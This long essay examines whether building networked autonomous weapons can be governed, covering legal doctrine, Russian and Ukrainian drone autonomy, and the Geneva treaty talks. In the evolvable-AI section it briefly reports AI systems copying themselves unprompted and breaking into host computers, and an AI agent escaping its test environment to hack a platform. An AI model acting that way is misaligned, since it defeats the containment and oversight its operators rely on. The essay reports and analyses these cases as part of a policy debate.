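# Can the decision to build groups of autonomous lethal machines be governed?

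## What is being decided, and what "no natural law forbids it" means

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. Diplomats and lawyers usually call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, while campaigners prefer "killer robots". Navies and air defence units have had some of them for decades, but the effort to connect them is newer. A machine community is a group of autonomous weapons that share information and divide tasks among themselves without a person directing each one. For instance, one drone might find a vehicle and leave the attack to another that is closer and carries a heavier charge.

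No law of physics prevents groups of autonomous lethal machines, so their existence depends on decisions by the ministry that orders them, the company that takes the contract, the engineers who write the software and the government that permits the sale. Treaties, military orders, licences and refusals can sometimes change these decisions. "No natural law forbids it" can also be read as a claim about morality or international law. The moral claim is contested. The legal claim is fairly accurate about building these weapons but a poor description of the rules on using them.

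### Weapons that select their own targets

The definition depends on what the machine does, not on how intelligent it is. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on AI in armed conflict, sorts weapons by the human's place in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon does nothing until a person acts, as with a pistol. With a human on the loop, the machine makes some decisions and a person can always step in; the entry's example is a rifle that picks the moment to fire at a target its user has chosen. With the human out of the loop, the weapon both selects and engages targets. A sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in a set area is one example. The entry puts the US Navy's Phalanx, a ship's gun used against incoming missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, in this category too.

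These boundaries are blurry. A commander who can switch a sentry gun on and off seems to be a human on the loop, but has little control over any particular shot because the gun fires faster than anyone could object. States have an interest in where the line is drawn, since a weapon outside the definition is exempt from any rule that relies on it. The draft text under negotiation in Geneva also defines the weapon by what it does without human intervention.

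The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), adds that an autonomous weapon, unlike a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates, can select targets its users did not know about when they launched it. The term still covers a wide range of machines, from a gun that fires only at fast objects approaching a warship to a drone that searches a town for people who look like soldiers.

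### From one drone to a group

The simplest case, a single drone that attacks alone, already exists. The technology for recognising a target comes largely from computer vision, which driverless cars also use to recognise pedestrians.

Networked drones that share targets also exist in early forms, and small groups of them have flown in the war in Ukraine. A drone in such a group may attack a target it never observed, relying on another machine's identification, so one mistake can lead to several attacks. The group can continue its mission after losing members. A person who authorises a mission for the whole group knows less about each attack than one who authorises attacks individually, even if the controls are the same.

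A group that also repairs, supplies or copies itself is hypothetical, but some of these abilities are closer than others. Docking stations that recharge civilian drones without human help are already on sale. Software is easy to copy, and AI systems have begun to copy themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which systems did so without an explicit prompt, and others in which they broke into host computers to do it. Copying a drone is harder because it takes motors, batteries, chips and explosives, and people run the mines and factories that supply them. For now, a machine community can grow only as fast as human organisations agree to supply it, so anyone who wants to govern such a group can try to do so through those supplies.

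*Warfare* also mentions a possible machine with "a loop of its own" that has something like moral agency and might bear responsibility for its acts. According to the entry, no such machine exists. None of the problems of building or banning machine communities depends on such a machine.

### Physics permits it

No known physical law rules out even the hypothetical group. Living things are the best evidence. Bacteria copy themselves from raw materials, and ants divide labour without a commander. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry calls evolution "substrate-neutral", meaning that it works in computers as well as in carbon. One of his examples is Tierra, a digital environment in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and arms races appeared there without anyone designing them.

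Physics does constrain these machines, since a small drone's battery limits its range and radio links fail under jamming. But such limits tend to shift, and experts have often been wrong to treat them as permanent. Boudry recalls that in 1933 Lord Rutherford dismissed the prospect of getting energy from the transmutation of atoms as "moonshine", and that Leó Szilárd wrote down the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the same day.

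No natural law forbids machine communities, but that does not make them inevitable. Poison gas and expanding bullets are also physically possible, and states have prohibited both. The claim that nobody can prevent machine communities needs a separate argument about how governments and companies behave.

### The argument from moral natural law

In moral philosophy, natural law is the tradition which holds that some norms bind everyone because of what human beings are, whether or not any government has enacted them. O'Connell argues from this tradition that autonomous weapons are already forbidden. In her view, the prohibition on force between states, the right to life and the basic principles of the law of war (the international rules on conduct in armed conflict) all express natural law, so no treaty, custom or clever interpretation can weaken them. She holds that the weapons are unlawful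 even without an express ban, though a ban would help to educate engineers and the officials who buy their work.

She gives several reasons why these norms rule the weapons out, one of which is that the weapons are unpredictable. A system that learns is a "black box", and even its programmers cannot foresee whom it will target. If a programmer specified members of ISIS, the system might come to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, because the Iranian authorities call them terrorists, watch them and detain them, which produces data resembling the data on ISIS. It could kill indiscriminately. It could also start a war by using force where no state had a right to use any.

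Another reason is that the law of war holds commanders responsible for what happens under their command. O'Connell endorses the conditions that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey proposed for meaningful human control: full awareness of the specific attack, the ability to notice unexpected changes, the power to abort, and time to deliberate. She acknowledges that a weapon that met them all would no longer be autonomous.

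No amount of engineering would remove her last reason. She holds that a machine can only imitate compassion, and that respect for human dignity requires a person to be present at the decision to kill. She compares killing without that presence to robots slaughtering cattle.

The usual reply is that machines might obey the law better than soldiers do. The US government has argued at Geneva that the technology could reduce civilian casualties. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of robots in 2005, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." It also cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. O'Connell answers that good conduct on the battlefield doesn't matter if there was no right to use force in the first place. This answer seems weak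 in the ordinary case, where a government is already at war and a commander launches a drone into it. It is stronger for machines on standby along a tense border in peacetime, where a single misjudged shot could start the fighting.

She answers the claim that the weapons are coming whatever the law says by replying that states which deploy them despite a ban will simply be lawbreakers. She is right that people can break a law without abolishing it. But that doesn't show that a ban would change what states do, and by her own account China, Russia and the United States have joined in opposing one.

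The strength of O'Connell's argument about unpredictability depends on a weapon's design. Engineers can freeze its software before launch so that it does not learn new targets in flight, though it can still misjudge a scene unlike those in its training. A gun that fires only at missiles over open sea leaves little room for the error O'Connell describes. Her argument about conscience covers every autonomous weapon aimed at people, but it may also condemn older weapons. A landmine kills with nobody present, and so does a long-range missile fired at a building its crew has never seen. Defenders of autonomous weapons say that a human made the decision earlier, at launch. O'Connell's argument works only if that earlier decision is too remote to count as a decision to kill the particular person who dies. People who share her view of dignity will probably find it obvious that it is too remote, but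 others will not, so the moral sense of "natural law" cannot by itself settle what states may build.

### What international law leaves open

Positive law is law that people have made. Between states, it consists mainly of treaties and custom, which is what states regularly do believing they are obliged to. The default under this law favours those who want to build the machines.

The principle that a state may do what no rule prohibits, which lawyers call the Lotus principle, comes from a court case about a shipping accident. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish vessel on the high seas, and people on the Turkish ship died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer, Lieutenant Demons, together with the Turkish captain. France objected that Turkey had to point to a rule giving it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it had jurisdiction unless a rule prohibited it. The Permanent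 Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927. In the judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, the judges reasoned that the rules binding states come from the states' own will, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

The case was about criminal courts, so applying it to weapons takes some care. The same passage also contains a large exception, which bars a state from exercising its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. The principle suits a government building drones at home much better than one flying them across a border.

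The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". Some states objected to the word "permitted", citing the 1927 Lotus judgment to argue that they needed no permission. Others thought a dictum from that case had little to do with nuclear war. The International Court of Justice (1996) declined to settle the dispute, because the nuclear powers had accepted, or at least did not dispute, that the law of war bound them. But it later adopted much the same starting point as the objecting states. It observed that a weapon does not become unlawful for lack of an authorisation, and that states outlaw weapons by prohibiting them.

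The judges then held, by eleven votes to three, that neither treaty nor custom comprehensively banned nuclear weapons as such. They held unanimously that any use must comply with the law of war. They split seven to seven on the hardest point, which the president's casting vote decided. The Court held that use would "generally" be contrary to that law, but that it could not say whether use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

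The judges' most useful holding for autonomous weapons is that the law of war applies to all kinds of weapons, including "those of the future". They noted that no state before them had argued otherwise. So a government cannot claim that a machine community is exempt from the rules because no one imagined one when the rules were written.

The Court also relied on the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. In its modern form, the clause provides that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The 1996 opinion gives little support to campaigners, who often argue that the clause already makes autonomous weapons illegal if they offend the public conscience. The judges called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology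 and had no doubt that it still applied. But they used it to confirm that general principles govern nuclear weapons, and did not derive a prohibition from it. It would be odd if the clause prohibited autonomous weapons when it had not prohibited nuclear ones. The campaigners' case is helped a little by the fact that the Court gave weight to decades of nuclear deterrence and to the reservations that nuclear powers had attached to their promises, since autonomous weapons have no comparable history.

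The judges were more cautious than O'Connell about moral natural law. Some states asked them to declare the fundamental rules of the law of war peremptory, meaning that no treaty could override them. The judges called the rules "intransgressible" but found no need to decide whether they were peremptory.

What remains is a set of duties that apply to any attack with any weapon:

- Distinction: an attacker must never make civilians the target, and must never use a weapon that cannot tell civilian from military targets.
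- Proportionality: an attacker must hold back if the civilian harm to be expected would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. (A separate rule of the same name limits how much force a state may use in self-defence.)
- Precaution: an attacker must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

These duties fall on people. A commander can try to meet them before launch by restricting the area, the time and the kinds of target. The longer a group of machines then operates, the more the situation changes from the one the commander judged. Proportionality is the hardest duty to meet in advance, because the military value of hitting a truck at noon may be gone by one o'clock, and a school bus may have parked beside the truck.

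An advisory opinion does not bind states, but it can have consequences. The Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) traces the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons back to the lack of a prohibition. States adopted the treaty in July 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021. The prohibition took more than twenty years to achieve, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

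### Blind evolution or human choice

All this assumes that somebody is deciding, but a debate in 2026 raised the possibility that at some point nobody would be. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI*, a paper on AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They argue that in ecosystem scenarios, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

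They do not find the breeder scenario very comforting either. Breeding cattle for milk did not make them better at escaping, but developers breed AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets humans stay in charge. Control that works only most of the time may also make matters worse, as antibiotics do when they spare the resistant bacteria. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, therefore demands in its announcement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that AI reproduction stay under centralised human control, and that this control be "absolute and complete".

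Boudry's answer builds on *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024), which argued that AI evolution resembles domestication, because people with foresight choose which systems survive and tend to choose docile ones. Müller and colleagues had pointed out that adversaries "select for offensive capability". Boudry accepts that some people will do this, but replies that it is still breeding, by bad actors, and that the harm comes from what those people want. He also doubts that ability brings a will to dominate, since chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster and are no harder to switch off.

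Müller and colleagues responded that breeders can test only outward behaviour, which may never reveal a rare catastrophic failure. They argued that regulators should not wait for proof when the stakes are this high. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objected to that use of the precautionary principle because refusing a technology also harms people. He blames the principle for deaths from the fossil fuels that people burned instead of using nuclear power. A reader of that essay raised a harder case, a recent incident in which an AI agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is a reason to doubt that containment works, but it does not show evolution, which would need variants that persist, reproduce and outcompete one another over many generations.

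For armed machines, Boudry's argument is the stronger one for now, since engineers and armies choose every new model of drone and factories build it. But the point about breeding for the wrong trait applies especially strongly to weapons. An army at war wants drones that keep attacking when the enemy jams their radio links. If the recall order travels over the same link, the owner can't call such a drone back while the link is jammed. People can therefore deliberately select for uncontrollability because it wins battles, without ever losing control of the machines' reproduction.

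Both sides want to restrict replication. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and Müller and colleagues want controls on replication in general. It is less clear what such a rule would measure. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a system for five properties: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether traits persist from one instance to the next, whether something varies those traits, whether something selects among them, and whether the system has access to the outside world. They would also require developers to keep lineage records. A present-day drone fleet with regular software updates has variation, inheritance and selection, all controlled by people, but it cannot make more drones. Giving a fleet that ability would be a human decision, which a rule could forbid in advance.

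### The stages of a decision

Nobody decides to have a machine community all at once. The decision is spread over stages, with different people in charge of each:

- Research: whether to work on target recognition or coordination between machines at all. Much of this work is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses.
- Design: which targets the weapon may attack, whether it waits for a person's approval, whether anyone can recall it, and whether it goes on learning after launch.
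- Production: who builds it, and in what numbers.
- Transfer: whether the weapon, its parts or its software may pass to another state or to an armed group.
- Deployment: where a force stations the weapon, and who has the authority to activate it.
- Use: whether to launch a particular attack. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply here.

A rule that covers one stage does not automatically cover the others. The International Court of Justice grouped the nuclear treaties roughly by stage. Some dealt with manufacture and possession, others with deployment in places such as Antarctica and the seabed, and others with testing. States that wanted a general prohibition argued that these treaties together amounted to a prohibition on use. The judges disagreed, saying the treaties might foreshadow such a prohibition but did not constitute one.

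A rule that covers only use also leaves a gap, because laboratories and factories remain free to develop and build the machines. Such a rule relies on someone being able to obey it at the time of an attack. Someone usually can when there is a single drone with a working radio link. But when a group picks its own targets out of radio contact, the last person who could have prevented a given attack may be the officer who launched the group, or the engineer who decided months earlier that it did not need a recall signal.

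## Why Russia and Ukraine are building autonomous drones

Russia and Ukraine are building autonomous drones mainly because each side jams the other's radio links. Most drones in this war are steered by a pilot who watches live video and sends commands by radio, so a jammer that drowns out the signal can leave the drone useless. Engineers in both countries have responded by automating parts of the pilot's job, starting with steering in the last seconds before impact. Some Russian drones now appear to choose their own targets too, and a few may coordinate with one another, though the evidence for coordination is much weaker.

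Autonomous weapons grew out of many fixes for the same problem, a few of which mattered far more than the rest. Nobody seems to have made one big decision to build them.

Most of the public evidence comes from Ukraine, where troops recover Russian drones and officials publish what they find inside. Outsiders therefore know more about Russian drones than about Ukrainian ones, but their information comes largely from a country at war with Russia.

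### From jamming to lock-on

A pilot has to get the drone to the right area, find a target, decide to attack it and steer until impact. The final steering was the easiest part to automate because the pilot has already done the rest. In this method, called lock-on, the pilot marks a target on the video. Software stores the target's image, finds it in each new frame and corrects the drone's course, even if the target moves. If jamming then cuts the link to the pilot, the drone keeps steering toward the target by itself. Some anti-tank missiles have worked this way for decades, so lock-on did not look like a new kind of weapon.

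According to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a study by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, both countries have concentrated on this kind of machine vision since at least mid-2023. Ukrainian developers took it up because their drones kept losing the signal before reaching their targets. One developer, Twist Robotics, had tested a targeting algorithm before the summer of 2023, according to the newsletter Trench Art.

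The early results were poor. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3, a drone that circles until it has a target, locking onto an armoured vehicle and then veering off into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer still called the technology "raw" in May 2025 and said that the cameras on small drones could not recognise a target from 500 metres.

Both armies also turned to an older remedy for radio jamming, a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable. Jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. Autonomy is therefore not the only way to counter jamming, but the cable adds weight that onboard software does not, which leaves less capacity for explosives and shortens the flight.

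Lock-on is now used at scale, though ISW concluded in June 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Trench Art reports that Ukraine's short-range drones got lock-on in large numbers from 2025 and its medium-range drones in 2026. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot who goes by Mex describes a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a tank and says that without the extra guidance "we simply could not hit it".

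The clearest Russian case is the Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found that every mass-produced version has basic lock-on. The software follows whatever stands out and moves in the picture, and does not distinguish a tank from a bus. The first version reportedly cost about $300, against roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets.

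With lock-on, a person still finds the target, chooses it and orders the attack, so a drone with only this feature is not an autonomous weapon. Developers and pilots on both sides describe this same procedure, so the evidence for it is fairly good. Claims that a drone does more need more care. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, has advertised hits on fast Ukrainian naval drones. These might suggest that software handled the whole final attack, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that a human had probably been steering.

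### From lock-on to choosing a target

Lock-on doesn't help if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has seen a target. One way around this is to let the drone search for a target itself.

According to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, a computer the size of a credit card is enough to navigate by camera and hold a target that an operator has chosen. A more powerful module, also sold to civilians, can detect and classify possible targets, so the operator only has to confirm the attack. Molfar's researchers argue that removing this confirmation takes no new technology. They also think low prices remove much of the reason for keeping it, because an army with enough cheap drones can tolerate an error rate of 25%. That may be true of the army's own losses, but the errors also harm the people the drones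 hit by mistake.

The Molniya seems to have taken this step. On 6 July 2026 one exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a *New York Times* investigation, summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone towards an area, and an experimental AI system did the targeting. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of the same investigation, adds that the drone was heading for the petrol station but crashed into a wall.

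If this is right, people chose the area and launched the drone, and software found and attacked the target. The finding comes from the Ukrainian military and its investigators, who are an interested party but did examine this wreck and several others. A powerful computer in the wreckage is not enough to prove that the drone picked its own target, because the same computer can run lock-on software.

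The V2U is a Russian attack drone that first saw combat in February 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence service examined recovered drones and found that the V2U navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the ground, and can "autonomously search for and select targets". The service also found only one satellite-navigation module, which it took as a probable sign that the Russians had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming, according to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*.

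At that time a person could still take over and fly the drone by video, using its mobile network modem and a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. V2Us that Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems, but CSIS reports that those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

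I would separate two claims here that the missing modem does not support equally well.

If a V2U has no modem, nobody can steer it or call it off after launch. That alone does not show that the drone chooses its target, since a cruise missile flying to stored coordinates needs no modem either. The evidence for target selection is the software, which reportedly includes a neural network trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people. Its operators still decide when and where to send it, and its developers decide what it can recognise.

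### Do the drones coordinate?

The V2U may also be the closest thing in this war to a machine community. Russia has reportedly launched it in groups of two to about six, with different colours painted on the wings. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has inspected recovered V2Us and now advises the president, described an attack by seven of them on the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. By his account, the drones detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and then dived.

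CSIS suggests that the drones recognise one another by their wing colours, which would let them coordinate without a radio signal that could be jammed. It calls the idea about the colours "inferential". It also says that when air defences hit one drone, the others evade and regroup. The military intelligence service, however, did not address swarming.

The date of the attack is another reason for doubt, because V2Us still carried modems that summer. Operators could therefore have directed the attack on Velykyi Burluk, or the drones could have exchanged messages over the phone network. Even if the drones chose the targets, it is unclear what went wrong. Long War Journal points out that the software may have failed to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones, or that its makers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them.

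### Mesh networks and the attacks on Kyiv

A network can also keep a pilot in control, as it does with Russia's long-range Geran drones, which were developed from the Iranian Shahed. In early February 2026 SpaceX blocked the unauthorised Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using to control drones by satellite. Moroziuk (2026) explains in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that Russia replaced them with mesh radio. Each drone carries a radio that passes signals to the next, in a chain that starts at ground stations near the front or along the Russian and Belarusian borders. If one drone drops out, the signal can take another route. Video travels back along the chain, so a distant operator can see the drone's camera view and steer it.

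In September 2026 Russia published footage of a strike on the Inkom business centre in Kyiv. Beskrestnov says a jet-powered Geran-5 hit the building while a second drone circled nearly three kilometres up, relaying the signal and filming. The footage supports the claim that a live link worked despite the city's jammers. These drones share data but are not a machine community, because a person directs the attack.

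It is unclear whether people or the drones themselves chose the targets in the attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026. Heins (2026), in *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10, including 16-year-old*, reports that the drones killed 10 people and injured 59. One damaged the German embassy and a car park beside the National Opera. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that the drones used an autonomous guidance system. But "autonomous guidance" can mean navigating without satellites, holding a target that an operator has marked, or choosing a target. Molfar's researchers report that the Geran-4 and Geran-5 carry a module for navigating without satellites. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the Geran-4 as detecting and striking targets on its own. Neither account shows what any particular drone did over Kyiv that day.

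The *Financial Times* reported the next day that Russia was increasingly attacking Kyiv with drones that detect targets automatically, to get round jamming. In Skuratov's (2026) summary of that report, *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, Beskrestnov says that a jammed drone running the standard program keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, while one running another program strikes anywhere. If he is right, the Ukrainian jammers that protect the city can also cause the drone to choose its own target.

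Kryzhanivska also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who argues that Russia is using Ukrainian cities as a test range. He counts 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours, and thinks Russia uses civilians' videos to see how well the guidance worked. Russia probably learns from these attacks, but that doesn't show it launches them for this purpose. In Skuratov's summary, Oleksii Melnyk of the Razumkov Centre, a Kyiv think tank, gives the simpler explanation that Russia turned to attacking civilians and the rear after failing to advance at the front.

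### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots stand out more for their number than for their autonomy. They completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures cited in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). Small Russian drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots now bring supplies and carry out the wounded. The vast majority of missions are simple supply runs. Units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment, which gives them a reason to use robots and perhaps also to overcount their missions.

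In an attack that became public in early November, Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 armed robots at Russian positions near Lyman without infantry. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* lists 18 robots with paired anti-tank launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight packed with explosives. People controlled them remotely. Russian sources say Russian drones stopped the robots, and Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the drones won. Axe was writing for a Ukrainian outlet, which makes this more credible than the Russian claim alone.

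The assault kept soldiers off the battlefield, but they still decided whether to fire. It also created a new reason for autonomy, because hills and plants block radio signals near the ground, which makes jamming an even bigger problem for these robots than for aircraft. 24 Канал argues that larger assaults will need either fibre-optic control or some AI.

Later that month the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard reported that a ground robot had travelled nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* relays the claim, which rests on the regiment's own video. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand to make a three-dimensional model of it, and the robot then followed the route while checking for obstacles. The regiment hopes to use the technology to evacuate the wounded,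 and nothing in its account suggests that the robot chose or attacked a target.

In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital transformation minister, announced a "mothership" drone that he said could carry two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres and autonomously find, identify and strike targets. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the system's actual autonomy was unclear because it was still being tested. The claim came from the government and a start-up, which both had an interest in promoting the drone.

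### What the two governments say about human control

Russia's leaders present military AI as a matter of power and independence from foreign technology. In April 2025 President Putin told the commission overseeing the arms industry that AI would define the future of weapons, and called for "protected" Russian AI in command systems. Russia's draft AI law, which would take effect in September 2027, exempts defence and security. CSIS describes the result as tight control of civilian AI alongside "opaque, unconstrained military development". Internationally, Russia has opposed a ban on autonomous weapons.

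Ukraine's stated reason is to save soldiers' lives. The Defence Ministry says that ground robots make it possible "to minimize the risk to humans on the front". That reason applies to remotely controlled robots as much as to autonomous ones. The reason Ukrainians give for autonomy itself is jamming. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov predicts that jamming will eventually cover all of Russia, and that Ukraine's long-range drones will then need another way to find their targets. He describes telling a drone to fly in a certain direction and look for the first warehouse.

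Ukraine's record on human control is mixed. Its developers say a person picks the target before the drone locks on, and Molfar's researchers contrast Russia with a "civilised world" that keeps a human in the loop. But Fedorov advertised the mothership as able to find and strike targets by itself, and Beskrestnov's warehouse drone would do the same. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that the technology will outpace both countries' frameworks for human control. She thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years.

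A rule requiring a person to approve each attack might not achieve much. Molfar's study cites Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who point out that the software has already selected the targets an operator sees. People tend to trust the software's recommendations too much, and the faster these arrive, the less time the operator has to check them, until at the extreme the operator approves them without checking.

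### Who decided?

There is a good case that autonomy accumulated step by step. Volunteers designed the Molniya drone in garages, and the state paid for mass production after it had worked in battle. CSIS describes the Molniya's lock-on as a pragmatic response to jamming "rather than an ambition for full autonomy". Each side's jamming gave the other a reason to automate a little more, as in other arms races.

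Kronshtadt, a Russian company that relied on state contracts, began promoting drone swarms in 2021, including one in which a large drone would control ten small ones. CSIS found no evidence that the company ever fielded any, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

Molfar's researchers, however, conclude that Russia is deliberately moving towards full autonomy. They report that in 2023 a co-founder of the Russian drone maker Albatros told the Defence Ministry about talks with an AI team on guidance for small drones. A researcher at a Moscow institute was later named on patents for recognising military vehicles automatically. The talks and patents show that some people wanted drones to do more without an operator, but not that anyone ordered the whole sequence of steps. People who want smarter drones may still develop them one fix at a time.

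Still, some of the fixes were much more clearly decisions than others. Someone chose to leave the modem out of the V2U, and someone programmed a jammed drone to keep searching until its fuel runs out instead of crashing in a field. These choices determined whether a person could still prevent an attack, though the engineers may have seen them as ordinary ways to make a drone work under jamming.

A rule against "deciding to build autonomous weapons" would therefore be easy to evade, even in good faith. One engineer could add lock-on without building an autonomous weapon, and another could later remove the operator's confirmation as an update to an existing drone. A better rule would name the features that matter. For example, it could require a person to mark the target before any attack, and require the drone to abort if it loses its link before the target is marked. That would allow lock-on,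 fibre-optic cables and mesh radio, which all leave the choice of target to a person.

Such a rule would force an army whose drones are jammed to give up some attacks, and it would be hard to check. A missing modem is visible in a wreck, but the instruction for what to do after losing the link is a few lines of software, and the enemy's investigators are best placed to find it.

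## The Geneva talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

States have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2013 but have not agreed on any binding ones. In November 2026 they decided to spend 2027 and 2028 writing an international instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The current text mostly restricts how armies use these weapons. An earlier version also had a clause on making and selling them, but it covered only weapons that no one could use lawfully, and the chair removed it in September 2026.

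### Thirteen years of talks

The talks take place under the Conventional Weapons Convention, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, among them the United States, Russia and China. Its prohibitions are in protocols, which are separate agreements on particular weapons, such as the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes this practice as a de facto veto for any state that wants to block progress. The most recent protocol, from 2003, covers explosives left behind after a war. But the veto is also one reason the big military powers take part, since they can't be outvoted and so risk little by joining.

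The parties put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013. Informal meetings followed from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, whose members are government delegations, not independent specialists. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one work on the same document. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it, through many informal meetings and 30 days of formal ones over three years.

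Support for moving to negotiations grew during that time. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate based on the chair's text, 66 of them parties to the convention.

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution urging the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold reports 163 votes in favour, nine abstentions and five against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel). The resolution was not legally binding, and a vote for it did not necessarily mean support for a treaty, because "an instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines. A better measure of support for a treaty is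 the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, taken halfway through the November conference, though it includes states that were merely open to the idea.

### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with competing proposals to consider. A bloc of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol ready by the end. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee dealing with new weapons, had proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, according to the legal news service Jurist.

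Russia did not want negotiations. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions". He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought the weapons could reduce the harm of war. At the conference, Jurist reports, Russia raised procedural objections and cited a paper it had submitted in 2024, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

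China's position is less clear. O'Connell counted it among the opponents of a ban in 2023, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that during the drafting it joined Israel, Russia and the United States in insisting that the text cover only "lethal" systems. But China did not vote against the October resolution. At the September meeting, its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and asked for a next mandate acceptable to everyone. Either a treaty or a voluntary text could fit that statement.

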